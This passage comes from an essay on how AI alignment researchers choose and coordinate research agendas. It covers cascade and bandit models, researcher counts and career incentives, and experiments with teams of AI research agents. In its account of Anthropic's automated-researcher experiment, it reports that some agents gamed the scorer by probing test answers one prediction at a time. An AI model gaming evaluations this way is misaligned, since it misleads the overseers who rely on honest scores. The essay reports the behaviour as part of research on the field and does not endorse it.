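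Cascades also break easily, because they rest on little evidence. In the example with two agendas, one published result as reliable as a single researcher's signal is enough to make the next person use her own judgement again, even if hundreds have already joined the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public information on a queue of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. Without any, the queue settles on the right choice 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal over the whole queue, and to 98% with ten.

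A weak result published before anyone has chosen a research direction may lead early researchers to ignore their own evidence, so that later researchers learn less than they would have without that result.

The real cases offered as examples of cascades are less conclusive than the model. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children for decades without controlled studies to justify it. In England in 1938, regional rates of the operation ranged from half the national rate to three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone found was that doctors' opinions differed. Cascades would produce such regional differences, but doctors who trained at the same hospital might also share a habit without watching each other's choices.

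### Deference among alignment researchers

A pure cascade can happen only when people see others' choices but not their reasons. If everyone could see the evidence behind earlier choices, a long run of contrary evidence would eventually change the field's direction. Banerjee adds that people learn well from one another when their choices reveal how much they know. For example, if each person publicly gives a best guess of some number, the guesses converge on the right answer.

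Alignment researchers publish their arguments, so those who read each other closely are unlikely to end up in a cascade of this kind. A newcomer who knows only what respected people work on is at much greater risk. Researchers also differ in their skills and in what they count as success, and Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to start later and less often when the best choice varies from person to person.

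Personal accounts differ on how much alignment researchers copy one another. Nanda's deference in big decisions and Kidd's warning to newcomers suggest a good deal of copying, while Soares's remark that new leaders set off in new directions suggests little. All three could be true if leaders diverge and most other people follow a leader. But these accounts don't trace a chain of deference from one person to the next. A survey could do that by asking each researcher whose judgement she relied on, then asking those people the same question. If the answers led back to three or four people, the support of a hundred researchers would reflect only three or four independent opinions.

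An agenda may become more productive as people join it, because they can share tools and specialize, so crowding alone doesn't show that researchers are copying one another. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) models this effect. Its simulated scientists rate a theory at roughly A^α / P, where A is the number of people now working on it, P is the total contributions made to it so far, and α measures how much people gain from working on the same theory. Starting a new theory has a value of 1. If α is 2 and 50 people work steadily on one theory, it stays more attractive than a new one for about 52 rounds, until they have used up most of its novelty. The scientists then gradually leave to start new theories, and the cycle repeats.

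News affects the two kinds of crowding differently. When researchers benefit from others working on the same topic, each newcomer gives the rest a stronger reason to stay. In a cascade, later followers add no new evidence, so a modest surprise can lead everyone to leave.

### Waiting for someone else to try it

Cascades waste evidence that researchers already have, while free-riding reduces how much they collect. When results are public, everyone benefits if somebody tests an uncertain approach, but only the person who tests it spends time on it. Each researcher would therefore like someone else to go first.

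*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this as a game about slot machines. Each player can pull a safe arm, which pays a known amount, or a risky arm, which is either good and produces a breakthrough after a random time, or bad and never produces one. Players see one another's results, so they all become less hopeful the longer they go without a breakthrough. The paper shows that players experiment too little in every equilibrium where they base their decisions only on the current odds that the risky arm is good.

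Suppose an established agenda yields one unit of value a year per researcher, and a new one has an even chance of being good. If it is good, each researcher on it makes a breakthrough worth ten units every five years on average, or two units a year. The first breakthrough proves the agenda is good, and everyone moves to it. Researchers discount future value at 10% a year.

Let p be the chance that the new agenda is good. A researcher who explores it gives up 1 − 2p units of output a year. Each year she has a 0.2p chance of a breakthrough that raises her own output by one unit a year from then on. That increase is worth ten units today, so her expected gain from a year of exploring is 2p units. She should stop once p falls below 25%, where the lost output exceeds this gain. If ten researchers would all benefit from the breakthrough, the group's expected gain is 20p units, and someone should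 go on exploring until p falls to about 4.5%.

Without a breakthrough, the probability p that the agenda is good falls from 50% to 25% after about 5.5 researcher-years, and to 4.5% after about 15. Continuing from the first point to the second takes about ten more years of one person's work. If the agenda is good, that extra work reduces the field's chance of missing it from a third to 5%.

Free-riding is a smaller danger among people who mainly want the problem solved, because a researcher who counts her colleagues' gains as her own would keep exploring for as long as is best for the group. The game also exaggerates the danger in some respects. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) allow a bad arm to succeed occasionally too, so one success doesn't prove that an arm is good. They find an "encouragement effect", in which players explore more than they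 would alone because a good result may bring others in, and in some equilibria players take turns on the risky arm. In *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady show that in a wide class of such games players can achieve full efficiency if they can respond to what others have done as well as to the current odds. That is a realistic possibility in alignment, where the field is small enough that people know who has taken a turn on the unpromising work.

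Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, argue that scientists in general take on too little risky work when they choose for themselves, because each would rather let others do it. They therefore dispute the common view that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone, and suggest that encouraging people to pursue unpopular ideas can help.

### Whether researchers should talk less

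A field can also abandon a good approach without anyone copying or free-riding. In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 model, scientists share all their data with the colleagues they are in touch with and reason correctly from it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the model's design and tests how far its results hold.

For example, simulated doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old drug's success rate, but not whether the new one works 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and each starts with a random degree of confidence that the new one is better. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she prefers, then updates her belief using her own results and those of her contacts. The simulation ends when all the doctors use the old drug or all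 are nearly certain that the new one is better.

Zollman simulated this with three to ten doctors in different networks. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a cycle, the doctors form a ring and each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours. He also tested every possible network of six doctors. The more connections the doctors had, the faster they agreed and the more often they agreed on the worse drug.

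Bad luck explains the result. With success rates this close, the new drug cures fewer than half the patients in about 46% of batches. A few such batches in a row can lead every doctor in a complete network to give up the drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Doctors who overrate the new drug keep using it, so they do collect the data that corrects them. In a ring, only a few doctors see any one unlucky batch, so some carry on with the new drug and their neighbours eventually learn from them.

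Later, Zollman (2009) found that stubbornness can take the place of isolation. Scientists who begin with extreme opinions keep working on rival theories even when they see all the evidence. If they are also isolated, they do so for too long. One of his examples is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which was already old when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Their work won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

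Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model at least 10,000 times for each setting, with up to 100 scientists and a wider range of success rates. They found that limiting communication helps only when the question is hard. For ten scientists with 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network falls below two percentage points when the better method works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. It also shrinks as the group grows or as each scientist collects more data. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, scientists in the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average, while those in the ring found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

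They found a similar result in a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight scientists choose between a safe method that always yields nothing and a risky one whose average yield is 1, with a standard deviation of 9. Each scientist uses whichever method has the better record, but tries the other with a small probability. When scientists rarely explore, those in a ring do better than those who see everyone's results. When they explore often, those who see everyone's results do better, because somebody is always testing the neglected method. Both differences shrink when the risky method is clearly better or its results are less variable.

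Alignment looks like the hard case because few people work on any one question, experiments are often small, and nobody knows which agenda has the higher success rate, so isolation might help. Experiments with people give this idea some support. In one that Rosenstock and colleagues cite, groups searching for high payoffs seemed to do better with fewer connections when the search was difficult. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody can say which real communities match which settings, and a hundredfold delay would be terrible in a field that may have only a few years. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *The Social Structure of Science*, told students that most models of this kind show only how something could happen, and that philosophers were still far from using them to make good science policy.

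### Remedies and their cost in time

The obvious remedy for cascades is to collect people's impressions before they hear one another's. Banerjee shows that a large group does better if its first members choose without seeing anyone else's choice. If the first ten researchers in the two-agenda example do this and everyone after them sees how they split, the chance that the field locks onto the worse agenda falls from 15.5% to about 6%, or to about 2% if the first 20 do it. About three of the first ten will be on the worse agenda, but that is no loss in a field that ought to spread out anyway.

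Collecting people's impressions takes little time if everyone gives them at the same time, for example in writing before a workshop. Senior researchers can speak last. Forming an impression worth collecting takes more work, so it makes sense to ask only people who have already studied the question.

When a researcher quietly drops an agenda, others are left to repeat her work or guess at her reasons. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave colleagues more information by publicly explaining its change of direction. But one failure is weak evidence. In the slot-machine example, a researcher-year without a breakthrough should lower the chance that the new agenda is good only from 50% to 45%. If everyone leaves the agenda after reading the report, the field makes the same mistake as Zollman's doctors. A useful report of a negative result therefore states how much work was done and how likely that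 work was to succeed if the approach was good.

Researchers can still free-ride on one another's tests when results are published. Publishing makes every test useful to more people, but the person who runs it still has to put in the time and resources. She needs a salary or credit for exploring even if the test fails, or colleagues who will run the next one.

The last remedy is to delay consensus. In the models, this can happen when scientists see less of one another's work, start with stronger opinions, or demand more data before they drop a theory. *Better than Best* offers a milder method, in which people who find that several colleagues have better solutions copy one of them at random. A group that does this can eventually outperform one whose members always copy the best. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that such methods also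 do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Withholding safety results from colleagues would be especially hard to defend.

Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that scientists share everything while some of them keep testing the less promising option. This avoids most of the delay, since good results reach everyone at once, but it takes up the time of the people who keep testing. In the slot-machine example, if the uncertain agenda is good, ten more researcher-years on it raise the chance of finding that out from 67% to 95%.

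## What draws alignment researchers to popular agendas

Researchers can end up on the same agenda by copying one another, but they may also choose it because it has the courses, mentors, jobs and publications, which would attract people even if nobody cared what colleagues thought. How much that matters depends on how unevenly researchers are spread now, which the available counts show only roughly.

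### Counting people and papers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has the most detailed count of researchers by agenda. Arb Research estimated the number of full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) for most of the review's roughly 70 agendas. It also listed papers and posts from the year to November 2025.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time equivalents | Papers and posts listed |
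|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training and prompting | Over 500 | 43 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their failures | Over 100 | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | Over 100 | 34 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out a network's internal algorithms | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split internal activity into readable features | 50–100 | 44 |
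| Control | Get useful work from models that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Supervise strong models with weaker ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 6 |

The eight theoretical agendas with estimates total between 14 and 73 people. The interpretability entries total between about 380 and 930, but that counts some people more than once. The "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability entries, for example, have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60. Still, reverse engineering alone has more people than the combined upper estimate for the eight theoretical agendas.

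*Methodology* explains how the compilers made the list. They searched for papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and added the work of about 120 safety researchers and a year of forum posts. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links, and the compilers reviewed what remained by hand. They spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". The list probably omits people who spent the year on ideas that aren't ready for a paper, so new agendas appear to have fewer researchers than they do.

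The review is also a poor measure of growth, since it went from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025 partly because the compilers looked harder. Its use of language models caused some errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, pointed out that the company's entry had the right links but invented titles. The entry now has the real titles.

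A 2026 count covered every paper that the three main machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of these, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, compared with 27 on agent foundations and 9 on control.

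The conferences accepted nine control papers in more than seven years, while Arb listed 22 papers and posts on control for a single year. Control researchers evidently publish much of their work elsewhere, so a topic with few conference papers isn't necessarily neglected.

A third count, from 2025, found about 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active organizations known for technical safety work, roughly twice its author's estimate for 2022. It put each organization in one category, so all 40 people it counted at Anthropic are listed as interpretability researchers. Agent foundations had eight people across three groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many academics do safety work without calling it that. The total is therefore probably too low.

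### How many work inside AI companies

The counts disagree most about the companies. The list of organizations shows 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, about 15% of the field. Arb counts more than 500 people working on iterative alignment alone and says that the post-training teams at most companies do this work. Whether those people belong in the count depends on whether RLHF is safety research, which has long been disputed.

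Safety staff are a small part of these companies. Arb puts their share at under 5% in the company with the most and under 1% in the one with the fewest. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. She reportedly counted 3.4% of the staff at four companies as working on safety, but she did not define "safety". The number also varies widely between companies, from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI, according to other reports. The list of organizations has 15 for OpenAI.

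All three counts nevertheless show many people doing experiments on current models and few doing theory. They can't show why, because none of them involved asking researchers how they chose their work.

### The first course and the first mentor

A computer science graduate who has decided to work on alignment but has no agenda yet might start with a reading list or a course. Someone with several years' experience in effective altruism student groups observed that 80,000 Hours' introduction to the problem presented existing agendas and didn't seem to mention starting new ones. Students without a background in mathematics or machine learning could conclude that there was nothing for them to do.

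Courses seem to favour established work. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because courses need exercises with known answers, and an agenda has these only after people have worked on it for a while. Newcomers are therefore likely to learn first whatever was productive a few years earlier.

A new alignment researcher needs a mentor. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. With such low odds, applicants have good reason to apply wherever there are places. Established researchers offer most of them, so a newcomer is likely to begin on one of their agendas whatever she thinks of it.

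If each agenda in the two-approach example trains newcomers in proportion to its size, a field that starts at 80–20 and doubles becomes 160–40. Its chance of success rises from 0.68 to 0.76, against 0.79 for the best split of 200 people. The shortfall shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.04 because the neglected approach has twice as many people as before. Mentoring in proportion to size therefore keeps the field lopsided, but the imbalance lowers the chance of success by less as the field grows.

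That holds only if the neglected approach already has mentors. When nobody works on an approach, there is nobody to train newcomers in it, however fast the field grows, and an approach with three researchers loses a third of its teaching when one leaves.

Mentors also choose agendas that students want to work on. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients had pushed some academics in their field towards mechanistic interpretability. If students choose an agenda because it has mentors, and mentors take it up because students want it, the agenda can grow without anyone finding new evidence for it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.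 His centre works on other approaches, so he isn't a neutral judge.

Smaller groups can be hard to enter for a different reason. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for Dovetail, a new agent foundations group, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. A large programme can assess thousands of strangers, but a theorist hiring for a team of five has to vet them himself, in time he would otherwise spend on research. A neglected agenda may therefore recruit from its leader's acquaintances, even if it would benefit most from someone new.

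### Programmes that looked for breadth

Some organizers have tried to counter this pull. Refine, a 2022 incubator, was meant to help people develop new conceptual agendas. PIBBSS, a fellowship, draws on fields that study intelligent behaviour in living things and societies. Both programs tried to find candidates from a wide range of backgrounds, but Refine's organizers reported that both had to some extent failed to do so.

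The programmes may have few people from other fields because those people never heard of them or didn't think alignment was for them. If so, the programmes need to advertise outside the movement. Or people from other fields may have applied, but the selectors preferred candidates who could already talk about alignment, usually people who had read the same introductory material. In that case the programmes need to change how they judge applicants. Telling which explanation is right would require a breakdown of applicants and places by background.

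Even a programme that recruits people with new perspectives has to help them keep those perspectives. A biologist who joins a fellowship to bring in ideas from her field still needs a mentor, colleagues and a next job. If all of these come from existing agendas, she has a reason to take up conventional alignment research instead.

### Jobs, models and tools

When the graduate's fellowship ends, she needs a salary. The 2025 list has nine interpretability groups outside Anthropic, with 82 people in total. If a tenth of the posts fell vacant each year, an interpretability researcher could apply for about eight a year, and an agent foundations researcher for fewer than one. According to the list, MIRI's ten-person technical group closed in 2024, and the three remaining agent foundations groups together employ fewer than ten people. Someone who trains for a small agenda risks being unable to use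 that training if one employer changes its mind.

Companies offer more jobs, but their employees can't always publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspected this would be harder now. These are two people's recollections of one company. If they are typical, company researchers have a reason to choose safety work that reflects well on the product and to avoid looking for bad news.

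Access to models also influences the choice of topic. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that their work seems less relevant without access. Access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. But a student who believes that only company work counts may choose the topics that companies hire for.

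Free tools matter more outside the companies. Arb's list includes Anthropic's open circuit-tracing tools, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders and another for interpretability methods. With these, a graduate can start experimenting on a small public model within days and compare her results with other people's. ControlArena is a similar resource for control research. None of the ten works listed under natural abstractions is a tool or benchmark. That may be inevitable for now, since it is hard to build a benchmark for a concept that researchers are still trying to define.

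So far, alignment researchers have been drawn to agendas that are already large and to work that is easy to measure. The two tend to go together, because people build tools for agendas that many researchers work on, and those tools attract more researchers.

### Why papers come faster in a niche

Graduate students who are already producing papers have a further reason to stay in their research area. An alignment researcher argued on a forum that settling into a niche speeds up publication, because people in a niche already have working code, know the literature, and know the easiest way to get enough results for an acceptable paper. Supervisors can teach this approach to their students, who then finish their doctorates faster and more reliably. He thought this made a big breakthrough less likely, since breakthroughs usually take risky work unlike anything done before. He added that he wasn't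 sure he fully endorsed the argument.

Researchers whose careers depend on publishing a minimum number of papers have an even stronger reason to choose familiar work. Suppose a doctoral student has time for five projects and needs three papers. Each project has a 70% chance of producing a paper on a familiar line of work and a 30% chance on an unfamiliar one. The familiar projects are only a little over twice as likely to succeed, but the student's chance of getting three papers is 84% with familiar work and 16% with unfamiliar work. If a success on the unfamiliar line were worth three times as much to the field, the student would do more good there on average (4.5 units against 3.5), but would be much more likely to fall short of the three papers their career requires.

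In reply to the forum post, one reader agreed that academia rewards specialization too much, but thought that the effective altruism movement undervalues it, since a community gains more from people with skills that are hard to acquire than from another generalist. An independent researcher replied that he had considered moving to a niche with plenty of collaborators, because this would make his funding more stable and a later job easier to get. He decided against it because money and status already drew enough people to such work. He produces less as a result, and he hoped that grantmakers would take this into account.

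It is less clear whether conference reviewers also draw researchers to popular agendas. The 2026 count covers accepted papers but not rejected ones, and theorists may seldom submit. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave him three reasons for not publishing in academic venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. If those answers are typical, some agendas have few conference papers because their researchers don't try to publish at conferences.

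### Attention outside the conferences

Many alignment researchers rely on audiences other than peer reviewers. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in AI. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR.AI, said that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. A researcher whose standing depends on likes has less reason to submit to peer review and more reason to look for striking results that fit in a short post.

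On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where many alignment researchers post, discussions are quick and detailed, and an argument can do well without an experiment. Much of the theoretical work on Arb's list consists of forum posts, so the forums partly make up for the scarcity of conference papers for theorists. But to join the Alignment Forum, newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and moderators say that a job in alignment isn't enough. Authors who want to be accepted there must write for people who already share many assumptions, and some established academics think poorly of the site's ideas.

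Transformer argues that this closeness concentrates research in a few clusters. Its evidence is mostly interviews and examples. Language researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Another group of critics compared research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, and noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which if anything makes its criticism of the funder's circle more credible.

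Most of the growth in conference safety papers seems to have come from people outside the community Transformer describes. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, about 16%, though the true share is higher because the method misses some links. People outside the community don't need the approval of its forums or mentors, but they do need papers, so the pull of niches and benchmarks probably affects them at least as much as it affects people inside.

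### What researchers say in interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, summarizes interviews with 17 safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk, and asked the experts to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to others. The experts were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations (tests of a model's behaviour alone) and governance research.

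Two of the agendas the experts named are among the most popular technical agendas in the later counts. When asked for their own views, the experts largely named what many other people work on. One would expect this if the agendas are promising, but also if people's impressions come from the same mentors, colleagues and reading, which still influence them when they are asked not to defer.

The experts also named mistakes that the safety community had made. Common answers included being too insular and not thinking independently enough, which fits the complaint about groupthink. Another was relying too much on theoretical argument, so at least some of the experts would have seen a move from theory to experiment as an improvement.

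The sample may have tilted the answers that way. The interviewer chose people partly for diversity and seniority and partly because they were easy to reach. He approached staff at MIRI, the best-known centre of theoretical work, but none was available. He warns readers not to give the results much weight, and the interviews are more than two years old.

Daniel Filan, an interviewee, said that not long before, many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Now they expected it to resemble a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake. Seven interviewees thought the first human-level AI would be much like current language models, and four leaned the other way.

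### Whether the field drifts towards easy problems

In December 2024 John Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, even though those problems aren't the ones that will decide whether humanity survives. He compared these researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Researchers could crowd into popular agendas even if nobody copied a colleague or sought credit. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Those on the hard problem have little to show for a year's work, so 40% of them move to the easy one each year, and nobody moves the other way. After three years, 11 are left on the hard problem and 89 are on the easy one. Each person who moved could fairly say that she wasn't getting anywhere.

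Wentworth works on natural abstractions, one of the smallest agendas on Arb's list, so he has a personal stake in the matter, as Kidd had in mentorship. But he may also know better than most what it is like to do work that produces few results.

Two experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* had already replied that researchers should concentrate on the possibility that human-level AI comes from current methods, however likely that is, because current models are the ones they can study. They compared this to a truck swerving towards you, which deserves your attention even if heart disease is more likely to kill you. The argument holds if the visible danger is real and working on it leaves effort for other problems, but Wentworth complains that it leaves almost none.

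Another reply is that a problem may be easy because alignment is easy. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, the problems that are easy to work on are the ones that need solving. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind would add that without a test on today's models, researchers can't tell whether they are making progress on a hard problem or fooling themselves. If the optimistic scenario is wrong, following either reply leaves the hard problems neglected.

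The best split of researchers also depends on the size of the field. Suppose the hard problem is like the weaker approach in the earlier example where the weaker approach responds more slowly to effort. A small field should ignore the hard problem, a field of 100 should put about half its people on it, and a field of 300 should put about 194 on it. Working on what is easy was therefore sensible when alignment had a few dozen researchers, but the case for it weakens as the field grows. The same holds if the easy problem has a moderately higher ceiling, but not if the hard problem is close to hopeless.

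Theory's share of the field may have fallen because researchers left theory or because nearly everyone who joined later chose other work, so the counts don't prove that researchers have drifted. The two causes have different remedies, and following the same researchers over several years would distinguish them. Nanda's team did narrow its goals, but giving up a method that doesn't work is different from giving up a question because it is hard.

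### Reasons to join the crowd

A newcomer may do more good on a popular agenda even if it has too many people. She gets a supervisor who knows the common mistakes, software that works, and colleagues who notice when a result is wrong. Alone on a neglected agenda, she may need a year to build the kind of tools that an interpretability student can download. By the earlier calculation, at an 80–20 split she should still choose the neglected approach unless she would be less than 8% as productive there. Someone with no mentor and no tools could be that unproductive in her first year, but is unlikely to remain so for a whole career. That suggests learning to do research on a popular agenda and then moving to a neglected one. This works only if she does move, which is harder once she has established a niche.

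Researchers can also correct mistakes faster in a popular agenda. Sparse coding had 44 papers and posts on Arb's list, and critics found that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features from a network with random weights, and that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results and made the method a lower priority. Three people working on an agenda would probably have taken much longer to find such flaws. The next count should show whether researchers have left in response to these findings or stayed because of the tools, mentors and half-finished doctorates.

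Early in 2025, researchers reported emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Within the year, Arb counted 17 papers and posts and estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it. The finding was surprising, bore directly on how training can go wrong, and was easy to reproduce. These are good reasons to take up a topic, but easy reproduction also attracts researchers who need to publish quickly. The number of people who joined is weak evidence of their reasons.

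## Assigning and agreeing research directions

Courses, mentors and jobs lead many newcomers to the same few agendas. A planner could assign some of them to other agendas, or researchers could agree among themselves who will work on what. How much either would help depends mostly on how many researchers there are per agenda.

### How much coordination can add

Suppose ten researchers each pick one of ten agendas at random. The chance that nobody picks a given agenda is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so on average they cover about 6.5 agendas. If a planner assigns them, or they arrange it among themselves, they cover all ten. In general, n researchers who choose at random among m agendas cover on average

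m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n)

The advantage of assignment shrinks quickly as the number of researchers grows. With ten agendas, 20 researchers choosing at random cover 8.8 of them on average, and 30 cover 9.6. With 100 researchers, the chance that any agenda is left empty is less than 1 in 3,000.

If researchers choose agendas at random, the share of agendas covered depends mainly on the number of researchers per agenda. A hundred researchers choosing among 100 agendas would cover only about 63. Arb Research sorted the field into roughly 70 agendas, and 100 researchers would cover about 53 of them. Six hundred, close to the 2025 count of technical safety staff, would cover all 70 about 99% of the time.

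Real researchers don't choose agendas uniformly at random, and an agenda that each researcher has a 1% chance of choosing has a 37% chance of getting nobody from a field of 100. In a large field, a planner therefore mostly helps the unpopular agendas. A planner also helps when agendas need a minimum number of people. If ten agendas each need ten people, 100 researchers choosing uniformly at random will fully staff only about 5.5 of them on average, while a planner can staff all ten.

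If neither direction needs a critical mass of researchers, a planner adds very little to a field of 100 people with two good options, because even coin tosses would split them almost evenly, which is close to the best split.

### Moving a whole laboratory

Someone who controls only part of a field can start an approach that no individual could start alone, as Kitcher argued of directors who take their staff with them. When each approach needs 40 people and all 100 researchers are on the better one, a person who moves alone to the other adds almost nothing to the field's chance of success. Five who move together add 0.013, and 20 add 0.15. A director with 40 staff could raise the neglected approach to its highest chance of success without persuading anyone outside her laboratory.

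The drawback is that a laboratory makes only one choice. If 100 researchers belong to ten laboratories of ten, and each director picks one of ten agendas at random, they cover 6.5 agendas on average, the same as ten people choosing alone. If each agenda needs ten people, that is still better than 100 individuals choosing at random, who would fully staff 5.5. If each needs only five, the individuals would fully staff about 9.8 and the laboratories still only 6.5. Choosing as laboratories therefore helps agendas that need large teams, but it leaves more of the small ones empty unless the directors coordinate too.

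### Nine agents on one alignment problem

Nobody can run a research field twice to see whether assigned directions help, but an experimenter can start two teams of AI research agents from the same point and assign different directions to the agents in only one team.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did this in April 2026 with agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model taught a larger one to judge which of two chat responses was better. The score, called performance gap recovered, was 0 if the larger model did no better than the small one and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

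Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes two teams of nine agents. Each agent had its own workspace, read its teammates' findings on a shared forum, and could submit results for scoring as often as it liked. In one team, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, one agent's prompt recommended interpretability tools, and another's suggested giving some training examples more weight than others. Agents in the other team had no such directions.

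To measure diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, distillation and data filtering. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution across these families. Entropy is zero when all the agents use one family and rises as they spread more evenly across families. Nine agents would score about 3.2 bits if each used a different family, and at most one bit if they were divided between two.

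Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. The coverage formula gives an average of about 6.3 of the eleven families for nine agents picking at random, so these agents probably spread out less than they would have by chance. This is unsurprising, since copies of one model with the same information tend to have the same ideas. The agents given different directions stayed spread out.

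The directed team also scored higher. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four earlier methods. The directed team reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Anthropic gives the undirected team's score as almost triple the human one, or somewhat below 0.69. Roughly half of the agents' improvement on the human score therefore came without assigned directions, and the rest may have come from spreading out.

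The best method also worked on two other kinds of task, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested on Sonnet 4. They attribute the lack of a clear gain to weak signals from the production model, and add that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

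The experiment is good evidence that copies of one model duplicate one another's work, and that a vague hint can be enough to get them to work on different things. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the researchers ran only one team of each kind. Agents could also score their work an unlimited number of times, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, though Anthropic says it disqualified such hacks.

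The result is much less informative about how to organize people. Human researchers have different training and reading, so they don't all begin with the same idea. They also can't find out within hours whether a direction is any good, so a person assigned to the wrong agenda might lose years, whereas an agent could soon abandon an unpromising start. The experiment had no equivalent of careers, mentors or beliefs about which agenda matters.

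One of Wen and colleagues' smaller findings is that planning research in advance can make results worse. In development runs, agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand. The pool was skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents committed to those ideas used up computing time that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than with none, although the researchers didn't test either finding at full scale.

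### Later experiments with agents

A larger experiment in August 2026 found no lasting benefit from different starting points. Chen, with Wen and Kirchner from the April experiment, reported it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five agents train small models out of particular faults. For one fault, giving harmful help in response to trick prompts known as jailbreaks, they compared teams with no human idea to start from, teams that shared one human researcher's idea, and teams in which each agent had a different human idea. They ran each kind of team seven times.

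Teams with five different ideas started out more diverse than teams with a shared idea, at 1.9 bits against 1.5 out of a possible 3, but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposed methods. By the second half of the run, both kinds of team, and the teams with no human idea, were near 0.4 bits. The three groups' scores were too close to tell apart, although the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

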